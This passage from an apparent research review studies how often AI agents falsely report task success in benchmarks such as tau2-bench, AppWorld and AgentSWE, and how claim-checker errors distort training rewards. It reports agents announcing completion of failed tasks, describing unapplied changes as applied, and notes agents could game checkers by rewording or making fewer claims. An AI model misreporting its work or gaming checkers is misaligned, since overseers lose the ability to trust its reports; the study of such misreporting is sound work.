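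Advani then searched the final messages of the failed runs for phrases that suggest success, such as "successfully" and "has been", and phrases that suggest an admission of failure, such as "I cannot" and "unable to". The search classified 616 runs as false successes (35.6% of the failures), 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. In a manual check of 200 runs, excluding the ambiguous ones, human labels matched 91.5% of the automatic labels (kappa 0.86).

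The 35.6% is a share of failed runs, so it can't be compared directly with the 37% of reports in the SWE-chat study. False successes make up 6.2% of all runs. Advani also does not count false statements in successful runs, though an agent can complete a task and still misreport a detail.

A more serious problem is that the final state shows whether the task failed, but not whether a particular sentence is false. Suppose an airline's rules forbid canceling a ticket, but the agent cancels it anyway and writes "Your reservation has been canceled." The task fails and the message matches the search pattern, so the run counts as a false success even though the sentence is true. The same error can occur when a customer asks for two changes and the agent makes only one and reports it truthfully.

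False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can also check the state of the system, which may make a false claim harder to maintain. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only one of the three areas works this way. The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

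For a second comparison, Advani used AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. At the end of a run, the agent can write "success" or "fail" in a database, and tests check whether it completed the task. This one-word report requires no claim extraction and little interpretation. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The analysis covers only two agent designs, because the others never reported failure, and the models include GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure is therefore weak evidence about current agents.

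### Language-model judges and simple classifiers

Advani also tested whether language models could recognize false successes in tau2-bench. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read logs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Their score was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

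The best judge reached only 0.64, and giving the judges the full task requirements didn't improve that result. Simple classifiers trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen. Confident language seemed to raise the judges' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete when the agent's final message claimed success than when it admitted failure.

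The classifiers' advantage is much less impressive once task area is considered. Only 15 of the 616 false successes were in telecom tasks, but 44% of the real successes were. Ranking every airline and retail run as more suspicious than every telecom run would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full collection. The judges could not benefit from this difference, because Advani balanced their test set across the three areas. When the classifiers were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, their average score fell to 0.70 or less.

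Another published comparison is misleading because the classifier and the best judge appear to have been tested on runs with very different rates of false success. When each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the judge catches 13%. The accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and roughly 45% of the judge's. At that 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes.

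The AppWorld comparison, where a classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, has a different flaw. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, but all 200 runs they were shown had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

There is still good evidence that these judges were poor at recognizing false success in tau2-bench. FaithDetector did much better on SWE-chat with a newer model and instructions to check individual claims, but the data and scoring are too different to show which change mattered. The classifiers are not a promising replacement because they learn which kinds of runs tend to fail and don't compare claims with the evidence. An agent in training might therefore fool them just by changing its wording.

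### Completion claims in AgentSWE

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. The researchers compared each coding agent's final report with its log, the files it delivered and the feedback it received during development. They counted a completion claim as unsupported only if these records contradicted it.

| | Building a new agent | Improving an existing agent |
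|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion, or 22.5%. One builder said its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Another reported that all the citations in its web-research agent worked, one round after feedback showed no matching citations. A third described improvements from a later version that it hadn't delivered.

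The number of claims counted as false depends heavily on the answer key. Only three of the 50 newly built agents scored above 50 out of 100 on hidden test cases. If a true completion claim required a score above 50, at least 20 of the 23 claims would be false, compared with six under Wang and colleagues' rule. Their rule is fairer to a builder that reports accurately on the tests it could run, but it will miss false claims that the records don't contradict.

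The researchers also asked some builders to add features to existing agents, and checked what the modified agents reported when they ran. In 13 of 33 deliveries (39%), at least one claim contradicted the agent's own logs or the state of the system. For example, one agent described a change as applied exactly once when the record showed that it had never applied the change locally. Each delivery ran on six test cases and was counted if it had even one contradiction, so the 39% is a rate per delivery, not per report.

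AI assistants proposed the labels in this audit, and the authors reviewed them. This procedure removes false accusations well, but reviewers may overlook contradictions the assistants didn't raise.

### Fifteen flagged messages, reviewed by hand

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents small programming tasks and scored the results with hidden tests, mainly to find out whether a file of written rules changes how agents behave. Dhuri also counted "over-claims", final messages that announced completion when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

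A phrase search flagged 15 possible over-claims. Dhuri read them all and kept 13. One of the two rejected messages, from Claude Code, began by stating that two functions were not implemented. Dhuri at first accepted even this one as an over-claim and rejected it only on a later reading. There was no second reviewer, so we don't know how often another person would have agreed.

Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI's Codex CLI working with the rules file. The file's rules required agents to make the program demand a special key for requests that a user might send twice. Codex added this requirement in places where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests mostly failed because they never supplied a key. Codex correctly reported that its own tests passed. In one message reproduced in the study, it also disclosed that the program now required the key.

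Dhuri notes that "over-claim" doesn't mean the agent lied about its tests, and calls Codex's reading of the rules defensible. The hidden tests show that the program didn't behave as Dhuri intended, but they can't show whether "complete" was a false claim, because that depends on which instruction should take priority. The 11 messages are also far from independent, since they come from four projects in which later steps inherited the problem from the first.

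The total of 13 could still be too low, because the phrase search missed many messages of other kinds. For example, it found only 7 of the 28 messages in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive action. Dhuri later searched for several kinds of missed statement, but not for missed completion claims.

### What state can settle and what needs a person

With a saved copy of the system, evaluators can check claims that can't be verified by reading the log. For example, if an agent pushed a fix to the staging server and never checked which version was running, the log doesn't show whether the fix is live. A program can check the version on the server, and a confident report won't affect the result.

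Checking a claim against the system's state works only if someone saved that state at the right time. Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the original systems behind the SWE-chat sessions, which is one reason some claims remained unresolved. A benchmark can save the state before and after every task, but its reports may be less varied than those from real work.

The final state reveals much less about how the agent got there. In the 29 February example, rerunning the date tests shows whether they pass now, but only the log shows whether the agent ever ran them. Working out how many tests the agent added requires a copy of the files from before it started, as well as the final files. Checking a claim about why something broke may require a new experiment that removes one possible cause at a time.

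Someone also has to decide what the report claims before a program can check it. People can use the whole conversation to do this, but two people may interpret a hedge or a broad assurance differently. Agreement between independent annotators is most informative for this part of the work.

A better test would combine the two methods. Two people could independently list the claims in reports from a benchmark like tau2-bench and judge each one using only the log. Programs could then check every claim that can be verified against the saved databases. Comparing the results would show how often careful people misjudge agent reports when they have only a log, which none of these studies measures.

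## Estimating error rates from a labelled sample

Bouchard and colleagues' two checkers found one unfaithful claim among the 410 they read, an error rate of 0.24%. Another 410 claims from the same extractor might contain none or four, so the rate needs an interval. The exact method looks for the highest true error rate, p, at which a sample this good would still turn up 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁴¹⁰ + 410 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁹ = 0.025

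The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is 1.35%, which is the upper end of a 95% interval and more than five times the measured rate. (The lower end is 0.006%.)

The formula in most introductory textbooks, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.23% to 0.72%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is much too low. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many kinds of interval in simulations of small evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail data:

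[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For one error in 410, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.04% to 1.37%, close to the exact interval. When a sample contains no errors, 3/n is a good approximation to the one-sided 95% upper limit, so 100 clean claims rule out error rates above about 3% at that confidence level.

### Claims from the same report

These calculations treat the 410 claims as independent, but they came from only 15 answers. An extractor that misidentifies a paragraph's subject may get several claims wrong at once, and a checker that opens the wrong log file may misjudge every claim that depends on the correct one.

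Repeated claims can also change the estimated error rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected. Many were repeats from different runs of the same question, and grouping the repeats left 160 distinct cases. The checker was right to reject 47% of the claims but only 37% of the distinct cases, because correctly rejected claims recurred more often.

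The formula that Kohli used to convert correlated votes into independent ones also works for claims. It divides the sample size by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. With 27 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the 410 claims would give an estimate about as precise as 113 independent claims would.

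FaithDetector missed 63 of 484 unfaithful claims. If those claims were independent, the Wilson interval for its false-pass rate would be 10% to 16%. But they are concentrated in a few reports, and the average unfaithful claim comes from a report with at least 4.6 of them. Nobody has published the correlation between FaithDetector's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for a checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem. If FaithDetector's errors within a report were as strongly correlated, the 484 claims would give as much information as about 167 independent ones, and the interval would be 9% to 19%.

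It is possible to account for clustering without estimating ρ, by resampling whole reports:

1. Draw 409 reports at random from the 409 in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims from each report drawn, and recalculate the error rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

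This is a cluster bootstrap. Using it with 2,000 repetitions, Yang and colleagues got an interval of 9.71 to 15.49 points for FaithDetector's 12.64-point macro-F1 lead over the baseline. The effect of clustering varies a lot between data sets. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors up to three times as large after adjusting for clustering.

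Resampling works badly when errors or reports are few. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how many facts a language model could recover from medical consultations. The model found 646 of 650 facts in 27 consultations, and resampling the consultations gave an interval of 98.8% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, which ignores clustering, is wider, at 98.4% to 99.8%. Allowing for clustering should normally widen an interval, so four errors were probably too few for resampling to work well. With no errors, every resample would give an error rate of zero and the interval would have no width. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items.

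Counting answers rather than claims is safer for Bouchard and colleagues' audit. One of the 15 answers contained an unfaithful claim, and the exact upper limit for that share is 32%. This is much higher than 1.4%, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about how errors cluster within an answer.

### Which claims to label

If an agent's reports contain 10,000 claims, 200 of them unfaithful, a checker with FaithDetector's error rates (13.0% false passes and 2.24% false fails) would flag 174 of the unfaithful claims and 220 of the faithful ones. It would pass the other 9,606, of which 26 are unfaithful.

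If 2% of claims are unfaithful, a random sample of 600 will contain about 12 unfaithful ones. If the checker passed one of those 12, the exact 95% confidence interval for its false-pass rate is 0.2% to 38%. The interval is this wide because most of the labeling effort went into confirming faithful claims, which don't help estimate that rate.

The alternative is to label a larger share of the flagged claims, where unfaithful ones are common, and then weight the results. Each labeled claim counts for the number of claims it represents:

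| | Claims | Labeled | Unfaithful among labeled | Weight | Estimated unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 394 | 197 | 87 | 2 | 174 |
| Passed | 9,606 | 400 | 1 | 24 | 24 |

The estimated prevalence is 198 in 10,000, or 2.0%, and the estimated false-pass rate is 24/198, or 12%. Both are close to the true values. Without the weights, the agent would look much worse than it is, with 88 of 597 labeled claims unfaithful (15%), and the checker would look much better, having passed only one of those 88 (1.1%).

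Even with weights, this design estimates the false-pass rate imprecisely. If one of the 400 sampled passed claims is unfaithful, the total among all 9,606 passed claims could be anywhere from 1 to 133, so the false-pass rate could be below 1% or above 40%. Narrowing that range requires finding more unfaithful claims in the passed group. The researcher could use a second checker to pick out suspicious claims for labelling, or label a larger share of broad assurances such as "All the requested changes are complete." Every passed claim still needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, because its weight is one divided by that chance.

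*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) used a design of this kind. A screen for numbers picked out 22 of the 500 claims that the study's checker had verified, and reviewers read those 22 plus 120 chosen at random from the other 478. The study keeps the two groups separate because pooling them without weights would overstate the error rate. The researchers could have combined them by giving each of the 22 claims a weight of 1 and each of the 120 a weight of about 4.

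Auditing only flagged claims takes less work than auditing all of them, and is common. In the cardiology study, 284 of the 606 rejected claims contradicted the guidelines, 235 were consistent with them, and the rest matched an outside source or another version of the guidelines. These counts are useful for judging how far to trust a rejection, but they can't be used to estimate how many false claims the checker passed, because the audit didn't include any passed claims.

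Dropped claims never reach the checker, so they are in neither group, and someone still has to search whole reports for them. Fox and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a language model can't simply take over this search. They removed one fact from a medical note and asked language-model judges to score both versions against the consultation transcript. Across eight judge designs, the incomplete note scored lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When they added or altered a fact instead, the figure was 79% to 94%. Detection of missing facts improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the incomplete notes.

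### Correcting the flag rate

Once a study has measured a checker's error rates, developers can run the checker on thousands of new reports without labeling them. But the share of claims it flags isn't the same as the share that are unfaithful. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening.

Call the prevalence π, the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b. Flags come from unfaithful claims that the checker catches and faithful claims that it wrongly rejects, so the flag rate is

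f = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b = b + π(1 − a − b)

The expression in the last parentheses is the Youden index, J. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (f − b) / J

In the example with 10,000 claims, the checker flags 3.94%, almost twice the true prevalence. Its Youden index is 1 − 0.130 − 0.0224 = 0.848, so the corrected estimate is (0.0394 − 0.0224) / 0.848 = 0.020, or 2.0%. If 20% of the claims were unfaithful, the checker would flag 19.2%, slightly too few. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any imperfect but informative judge, raw rates are too high below a certain prevalence and too low above it. For these error rates, that prevalence is b / (a + b), or about 15%.

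Lee and colleagues also derive the uncertainty. With n new claims, and error rates measured on m_U unfaithful and m_F faithful ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + π²a(1 − a)/m_U + (1 − π)²b(1 − b)/m_F] / J²

With FaithDetector's 484 unfaithful and 1,872 faithful test claims, the estimate for the 10,000 claims is 2.0%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, before any allowance for clustering. About three quarters of the variance comes from the false-fail rate. When nearly all claims are true, a small error in how often the checker rejects true claims shifts the estimate more than a large error in how often it passes false ones. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would therefore allocate about ten faithful claims for each unfaithful one. This split is suited to estimating prevalence and estimates the false-pass rate poorly.

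The correction fails when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to recommendations of items that don't exist in a catalog. On one film data set, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The formula also fails when the checker never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, though human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With f = 0, the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so the notes had no effect.

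### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen needs separate estimates of two error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs only the average difference between the checker's verdicts and the human labels. People label a random sample of the claims, and the checker judges all of them:

estimate = checker's flag rate on the unlabeled claims − (its flag rate on the labeled claims − the human rate on the labeled claims)

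Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 claims and find 11 unfaithful (2.2%), while the checker flags 21 of the same 500 (4.2%). The checker's rate is 2.0 percentage points too high on this sample. If the checker flags 3.9% of the remaining claims, the estimated rate of unfaithful claims is 3.9 − 2.0 = 1.9%.

With a prevalence this low, plain PPI turns out to be less precise than the 500 human labels alone. The checker's false alarms outnumber the unfaithful claims, so they add more noise than its verdicts remove. An improved version, PPI++, gives the checker a weight, λ:

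estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate on the unlabeled claims − flag rate on the labeled claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. The best value here is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 2.1%.

By Arawjo's formula, adding the checker's verdicts makes the human labels as informative as 1 / [1 − r²(1 − share labeled)] times as many labels alone, where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. For a checker with FaithDetector's error rates, r² is 0.74 when 20% of claims are unfaithful, and 500 labels are as informative as about 1,700 without the checker. When only 2% are unfaithful, r² falls to 0.37 and the equivalent is about 770. Arawjo considers a checker worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2.

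*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen if the labeled claims are a random subset of the claims under study. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI to rank language models with human-verified answers for 5% of the items, and its intervals covered the true values in 89% to 95% of cases. Choosing which items to label next based on earlier labels breaks the usual assumptions, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to this case.

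Lee and colleagues point out that PPI gives wrong estimates if the labels come from older reports with a different prevalence. At 20% prevalence, the example checker's flag rate is 0.8 points too low. If prevalence later falls to 2%, the checker flags 3.9% of claims, and adding the 0.8 points would give an estimate of 4.7%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 2%, because it assumes only that the checker's two error rates have stayed the same. PPI++ is therefore better when the labels are a fresh random sample, and Rogan-Gladen is better when they are old. Some researchers apply similar corrections to the training signal.

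### Why an estimate expires during training

If training makes an agent's reports more honest, prevalence falls, and a flag becomes less trustworthy even though the checker hasn't changed. This table uses the same two error rates throughout:

| Unfaithful claims per 10,000 | Caught | Faithful claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,740 | 179 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 870 | 202 | 81% |
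| 500 | 435 | 213 | 67% |
| 200 | 174 | 220 | 44% |
| 100 | 87 | 222 | 28% |

The conditions in the first row are close to those in which Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector, and the precision matches their published figure of 91%. By the fourth row, most flags are false alarms, so a developer who relied on the published figure would greatly overestimate how many flags are correct.

A judge's error rates can also change with the model whose answers it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judge one another's answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a false-pass rate of 32% on mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% on those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct answer from the stronger model,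 its Youden index on that model's answers would have been only 0.17.

The researchers used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, to make the comparison fair. The pattern held in all three subjects, for nearly all the judges, and with different instructions. Weak models' solutions often contained contradictions, which the judges noticed. Strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looked sound. Correct answers from strong models, however, were slightly easier to recognize.

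The study compares different models, not one model at different points in its training. Its judges had nothing to check the answers against, whereas a checker of agent reports has the log, so a more capable agent can't persuade the checker to overlook a missing test run as easily as a subtle algebra mistake. The results are probably most relevant to claims that need interpretation, such as why something broke or whether the whole task is finished.

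Reusing old error rates after such a change can make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 5% of the claims in an agent's reports are unfaithful both before and after the change, but the checker's false-pass rate rises from 13% to 50% because the unfaithful claims are now more plausible. The flag rate falls from 6.5% to 4.6%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence using the old rates is 2.8%, so the share of unfaithful claims appears to have fallen by almost half.

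*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden index of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A judge's error rates could also differ between two versions of an agent from different stages of training.

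Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for reward checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, and that nobody has directly measured how often a model in training finds false answers that its checker will accept. The obvious precaution is to label new reports throughout training. About 30 unfaithful claims would be enough to tell a false-pass rate of 13% from one of 50%. If 20% of claims are unfaithful, a random sample of 150 should contain that many, but if the reports improve and only 2% are unfaithful, the sample must be ten times as large, at 1,500 claims.

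## How claim errors turn into reward noise and reward bias

A developer can use fresh labels to measure how often a checker is wrong, but the policy learns from rewards computed from the checker's verdicts. Converting verdicts into rewards shrinks some errors and amplifies others, and a few become a consistent bias toward one kind of report.

The examples below use a false-pass rate of 13% and a false-fail rate of 2.2%, rounded from Yang and colleagues' figures for FaithDetector. The results are calculated, not measured. The 13% covers both extraction and checking, but the examples apply it to the checker alone, which may make the checker look worse than it is.

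### One claim

Let t be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, where "true" means that the record supports it. As before, a is the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. A claim that passes earns 1 and a claim that fails earns 0, so

expected reward = a(1 − t) + (1 − b)t = a + (1 − a − b)t = a + Jt

where J is the Youden index. With the example rates, a true claim earns 0.978 on average and a false one 0.130. The difference is 0.848 instead of 1.

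This formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the claim is true. If that holds, errors shrink the difference between true and false claims and reverse it only if J is negative. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) both start from this model, but they apply it to whole answers that are either right or wrong.

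Distorted claims fit into the same formula. Suppose the extractor turns a share w of false claims into true ones by weakening them, and a share s of true claims into false ones by strengthening them. A false claim then passes with probability a + wJ and a true claim fails with probability b + sJ, so the combined index is

J × (1 − w − s)

If 5% of claims change in each direction, J falls from 0.85 to 0.76. Extraction and checking errors therefore multiply, and a better checker can't make up for an extractor that changes what claims mean.

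### How training compares attempts

Suppose each report makes one claim, and that claim is true in a share p of the attempts at a task. The average reward is μ = a + Jp. GRPO subtracts this average, which leaves J(1 − p) for a true report and −Jp for a false one. The constant a cancels, so a checker that raises the rewards of true and false reports equally doesn't change these values.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Without errors this would be σ = √(p(1 − p)), but with errors it is σ̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)). El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors multiply the expected update by

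J × σ / σ̃

The last column shows this factor for the example rates:

| True reports in the group | σ | σ̃ | Strength of the signal compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 98% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

The reward signal is weaker when an agent is almost always or almost never honest, because extraction and matching errors then cause much of the variation in reward. For an agent that is honest 98% of the time, the signal is about three fifths as strong as it would be without those errors.

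These figures describe the average over very large groups. Small groups add a further distortion, because groups with identical rewards provide no training signal and the remaining groups aren't typical. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this distortion.

#### Does a weaker signal change the outcome?

In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of bad answers, u, changes at the rate

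du/dt = −η × (J / σ̃) × u²(1 − u)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, bad answers die out eventually, however small J is. If J is zero nothing improves on average, and if it is negative the bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the computing needed. The model does assume that the policy sometimes produces good answers to begin with, since training can't reinforce something that never appears.

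Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when this penalty is fixed, errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The errors weaken the reward signal, so the penalty balances it sooner.

The size of this loss depends heavily on the penalty's weight. With a weight of 2, their formula gives a policy that starts at 50% accuracy a final accuracy of about 76% with a perfect checker and 73% with the example rates. But *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used weights of 0.001 and 0.003 to train models to make fewer factual errors. At those weights, the formula gives practically 100% in both cases. Random errors would then mainly slow training, though a run with limited steps can still end with a worse model. Experiments testing these predictions have had mixed results.

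El Mansouri and colleagues show that if errors only scale the signal by J, subtracting a from each reward and dividing by J makes the expected reward equal to the true one. This correction has no effect in GRPO, however, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling. Their method therefore also replaces the measured standard deviation with an estimate of the one a perfect checker would have produced. The simple correction works in Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, but with one J for all tasks it amounts to a higher learning rate, and neither version identifies which verdicts are wrong.

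### A reward for the share of claims that pass

Real reports make many claims. To extend the formula to a report whose reward is the share of its listed claims that pass, we need several assumptions:

- Every claim is clearly true or false, and the record is correct.
- All claims count equally.
- The extractor lists each claim once, changes none and invents none.
- The chance of a checking error depends only on whether the claim is true.
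- Errors on different claims are independent. (The averages don't need this assumption, but the variance does.)

The expected reward is then a + J × (share of claims that are true), so it doesn't depend on the number of claims. A report with ten true claims has a true score of 1.00 and an expected reward of 0.978. A report with eight true claims and two false ones has a true score of 0.80 and an expected reward of 0.808. The gap between the two reports is 0.20 in true score but only 0.17 in expected reward.

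#### Dropped claims

If the extractor drops 20% of all claims at random, the expected reward stays the same as long as some claims remain, because the extractor is equally likely to drop true and false claims. An extractor that drops false claims more often than true ones biases the reward upward.

Suppose the extractor lists 95% of true claims but only 60% of false ones (invented rates). On average it lists 7.6 true and 1.2 false claims from the second report, so false claims make up 13.6% of the list instead of 20%. The expected reward rises to about 0.86 and the gap shrinks to about 0.12. (Averaging over every possible combination of dropped claims gives a slightly smaller gap of 0.11.) The extractor's errors now shrink the gap more than the checker's do, even though the extractor's overall recall is 95% for the first report and 88% for the second.

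#### Invented claims

If the extractor invents one claim that fails and makes no other errors, an honest report with n claims scores n/(n + 1) instead of 1. A three-claim report drops to 0.75, and a ten-claim report drops to 0.91. The same error lowers a ten-claim report with two false claims from 0.80 to 8/11, or 0.73, so the honest three-claim report scores only slightly higher than it.

This favors longer reports only if the number of invented claims doesn't grow with report length. An extractor that invents one claim for every ten real ones lowers honest reports' scores by the same proportion on average, whatever their length. Audits should therefore report invented claims per report as well as per claim.

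A reward formula can favor longer answers even with a perfect extractor. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses F/(T + 1) as one part of its reward, where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it has the same effect as adding one unsupported claim to every answer. An answer with three claims, all supported, scores 0.75, while an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91. The reward also includes a term for detail, log(1 + F), which favors longer answers more directly.

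#### How much the reward varies

The verdict on a true claim has variance b(1 − b), or 0.022, and the verdict on a false claim has variance a(1 − a), or 0.113. For a report with k true claims out of n, independence gives

variance of the reward = [k × b(1 − b) + (n − k) × a(1 − a)] / n²

The reward has a standard deviation of 0.046 for the report with ten true claims and 0.063 for the one with two false claims. The difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.078, less than half the average difference of 0.17. The less accurate report therefore gets the higher reward less than 1% of the time and ties about 6% of the time. If it had only one false claim, it would get the higher reward about 4% of the time and tie 22% of the time.

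If errors in the same report are correlated, the variance of its reward is multiplied by the design effect. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the reward for a report with ten true claims nearly doubles, from 0.046 to 0.089. Expected rewards don't change, so this is still noise, but it takes more reports to average it out.

#### When every report is equally good

Noise has the most influence when a perfect checker would give no training signal. Suppose each of the eight reports in a group contains ten claims, all true. With a 2.2% false-fail rate, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.978⁸⁰) that the checker rejects at least one of the 80 claims. When that happens, the rewards will almost always differ even though the reports are equally accurate.

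Dividing by the standard deviation makes these small differences look large. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, calculates that if seven of eight rewards are equal and one is higher by any amount, their adjusted values are −0.35 and +2.47. By symmetry, if a single false fail lowers one honest report's reward while the other seven are equal, that report gets −2.47, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, leaves out groups in which all rewards are equal, but it would keep this one because the error makes the rewards unequal.

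*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, because division can make rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce similar updates to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In the paper's test, training improved faster without the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the random error of the update that rises as the variance of the rewards within a group falls.

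In this example, all eight reports are equally likely to get a false fail, so the effects of these errors cancel out over many groups. But as an agent becomes more honest, this noise makes up a growing share of its training signal.

### A reward only if every claim passes

The stricter, all-or-nothing formula rewards a report only if every listed claim passes. Chen and colleagues use a similar reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, giving a response 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and the documents retrieved as evidence, and 0 if it finds any. Their model judges the whole response at once, so the claim-by-claim calculation below wouldn't describe their reward exactly.

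With the same assumptions as before, a report with k true and m false claims earns the reward with probability

(1 − b)ᵏ × aᵐ

The report with ten true claims therefore passes 80% of the time, and the one with two false claims passes 1.4% of the time. The gap of 0.79 is much larger than with the share formula, but the reward also varies more. Its variance is q(1 − q), where q is the chance of passing, so the standard deviation for the all-true report is 0.40 instead of 0.046. Relative to this noise, the strict formula separates the two reports slightly less well than the share formula, but it is slightly better at detecting a single false claim in ten.

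The main problem is length, because every true claim is another opportunity for a false fail:

| Claims in the report | All true | All but one true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 12% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 30 | 51% | 7% |
| 100 | 11% | 1% |

A report with 100 true claims passes about as often as a ten-claim report with one false claim. For a single claim, the errors in this table are pure noise because they depend only on whether the claim is true, but the formula turns them into a bias against long reports.

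Suppose half the reports in a large group have ten claims, half have thirty, and all are honest. After GRPO's adjustment, the short reports score 0.6 standard deviations higher on average than the long ones. More training data won't remove this advantage, because it favors short reports in every such group. An agent can keep benefiting from it by making fewer claims. Leaving out any true claim raises the chance of a reward by about 2%, and a report with no claims always passes unless the formula forbids it. With the share formula, adding a true claim to an honest report doesn't change the expected reward.

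Dropped claims also matter more here. If the extractor lists 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a false claim goes undetected about 48% of the time, because the extractor misses it (40%) or lists it and the checker passes it (0.60 × 0.13, or 8%). A report with nine true claims and one false one then passes 40% of the time, up from 11%. If the extractor invents a claim and the checker rejects it, an honest report loses its entire reward, whatever its length.

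### How an average error rate becomes a preference

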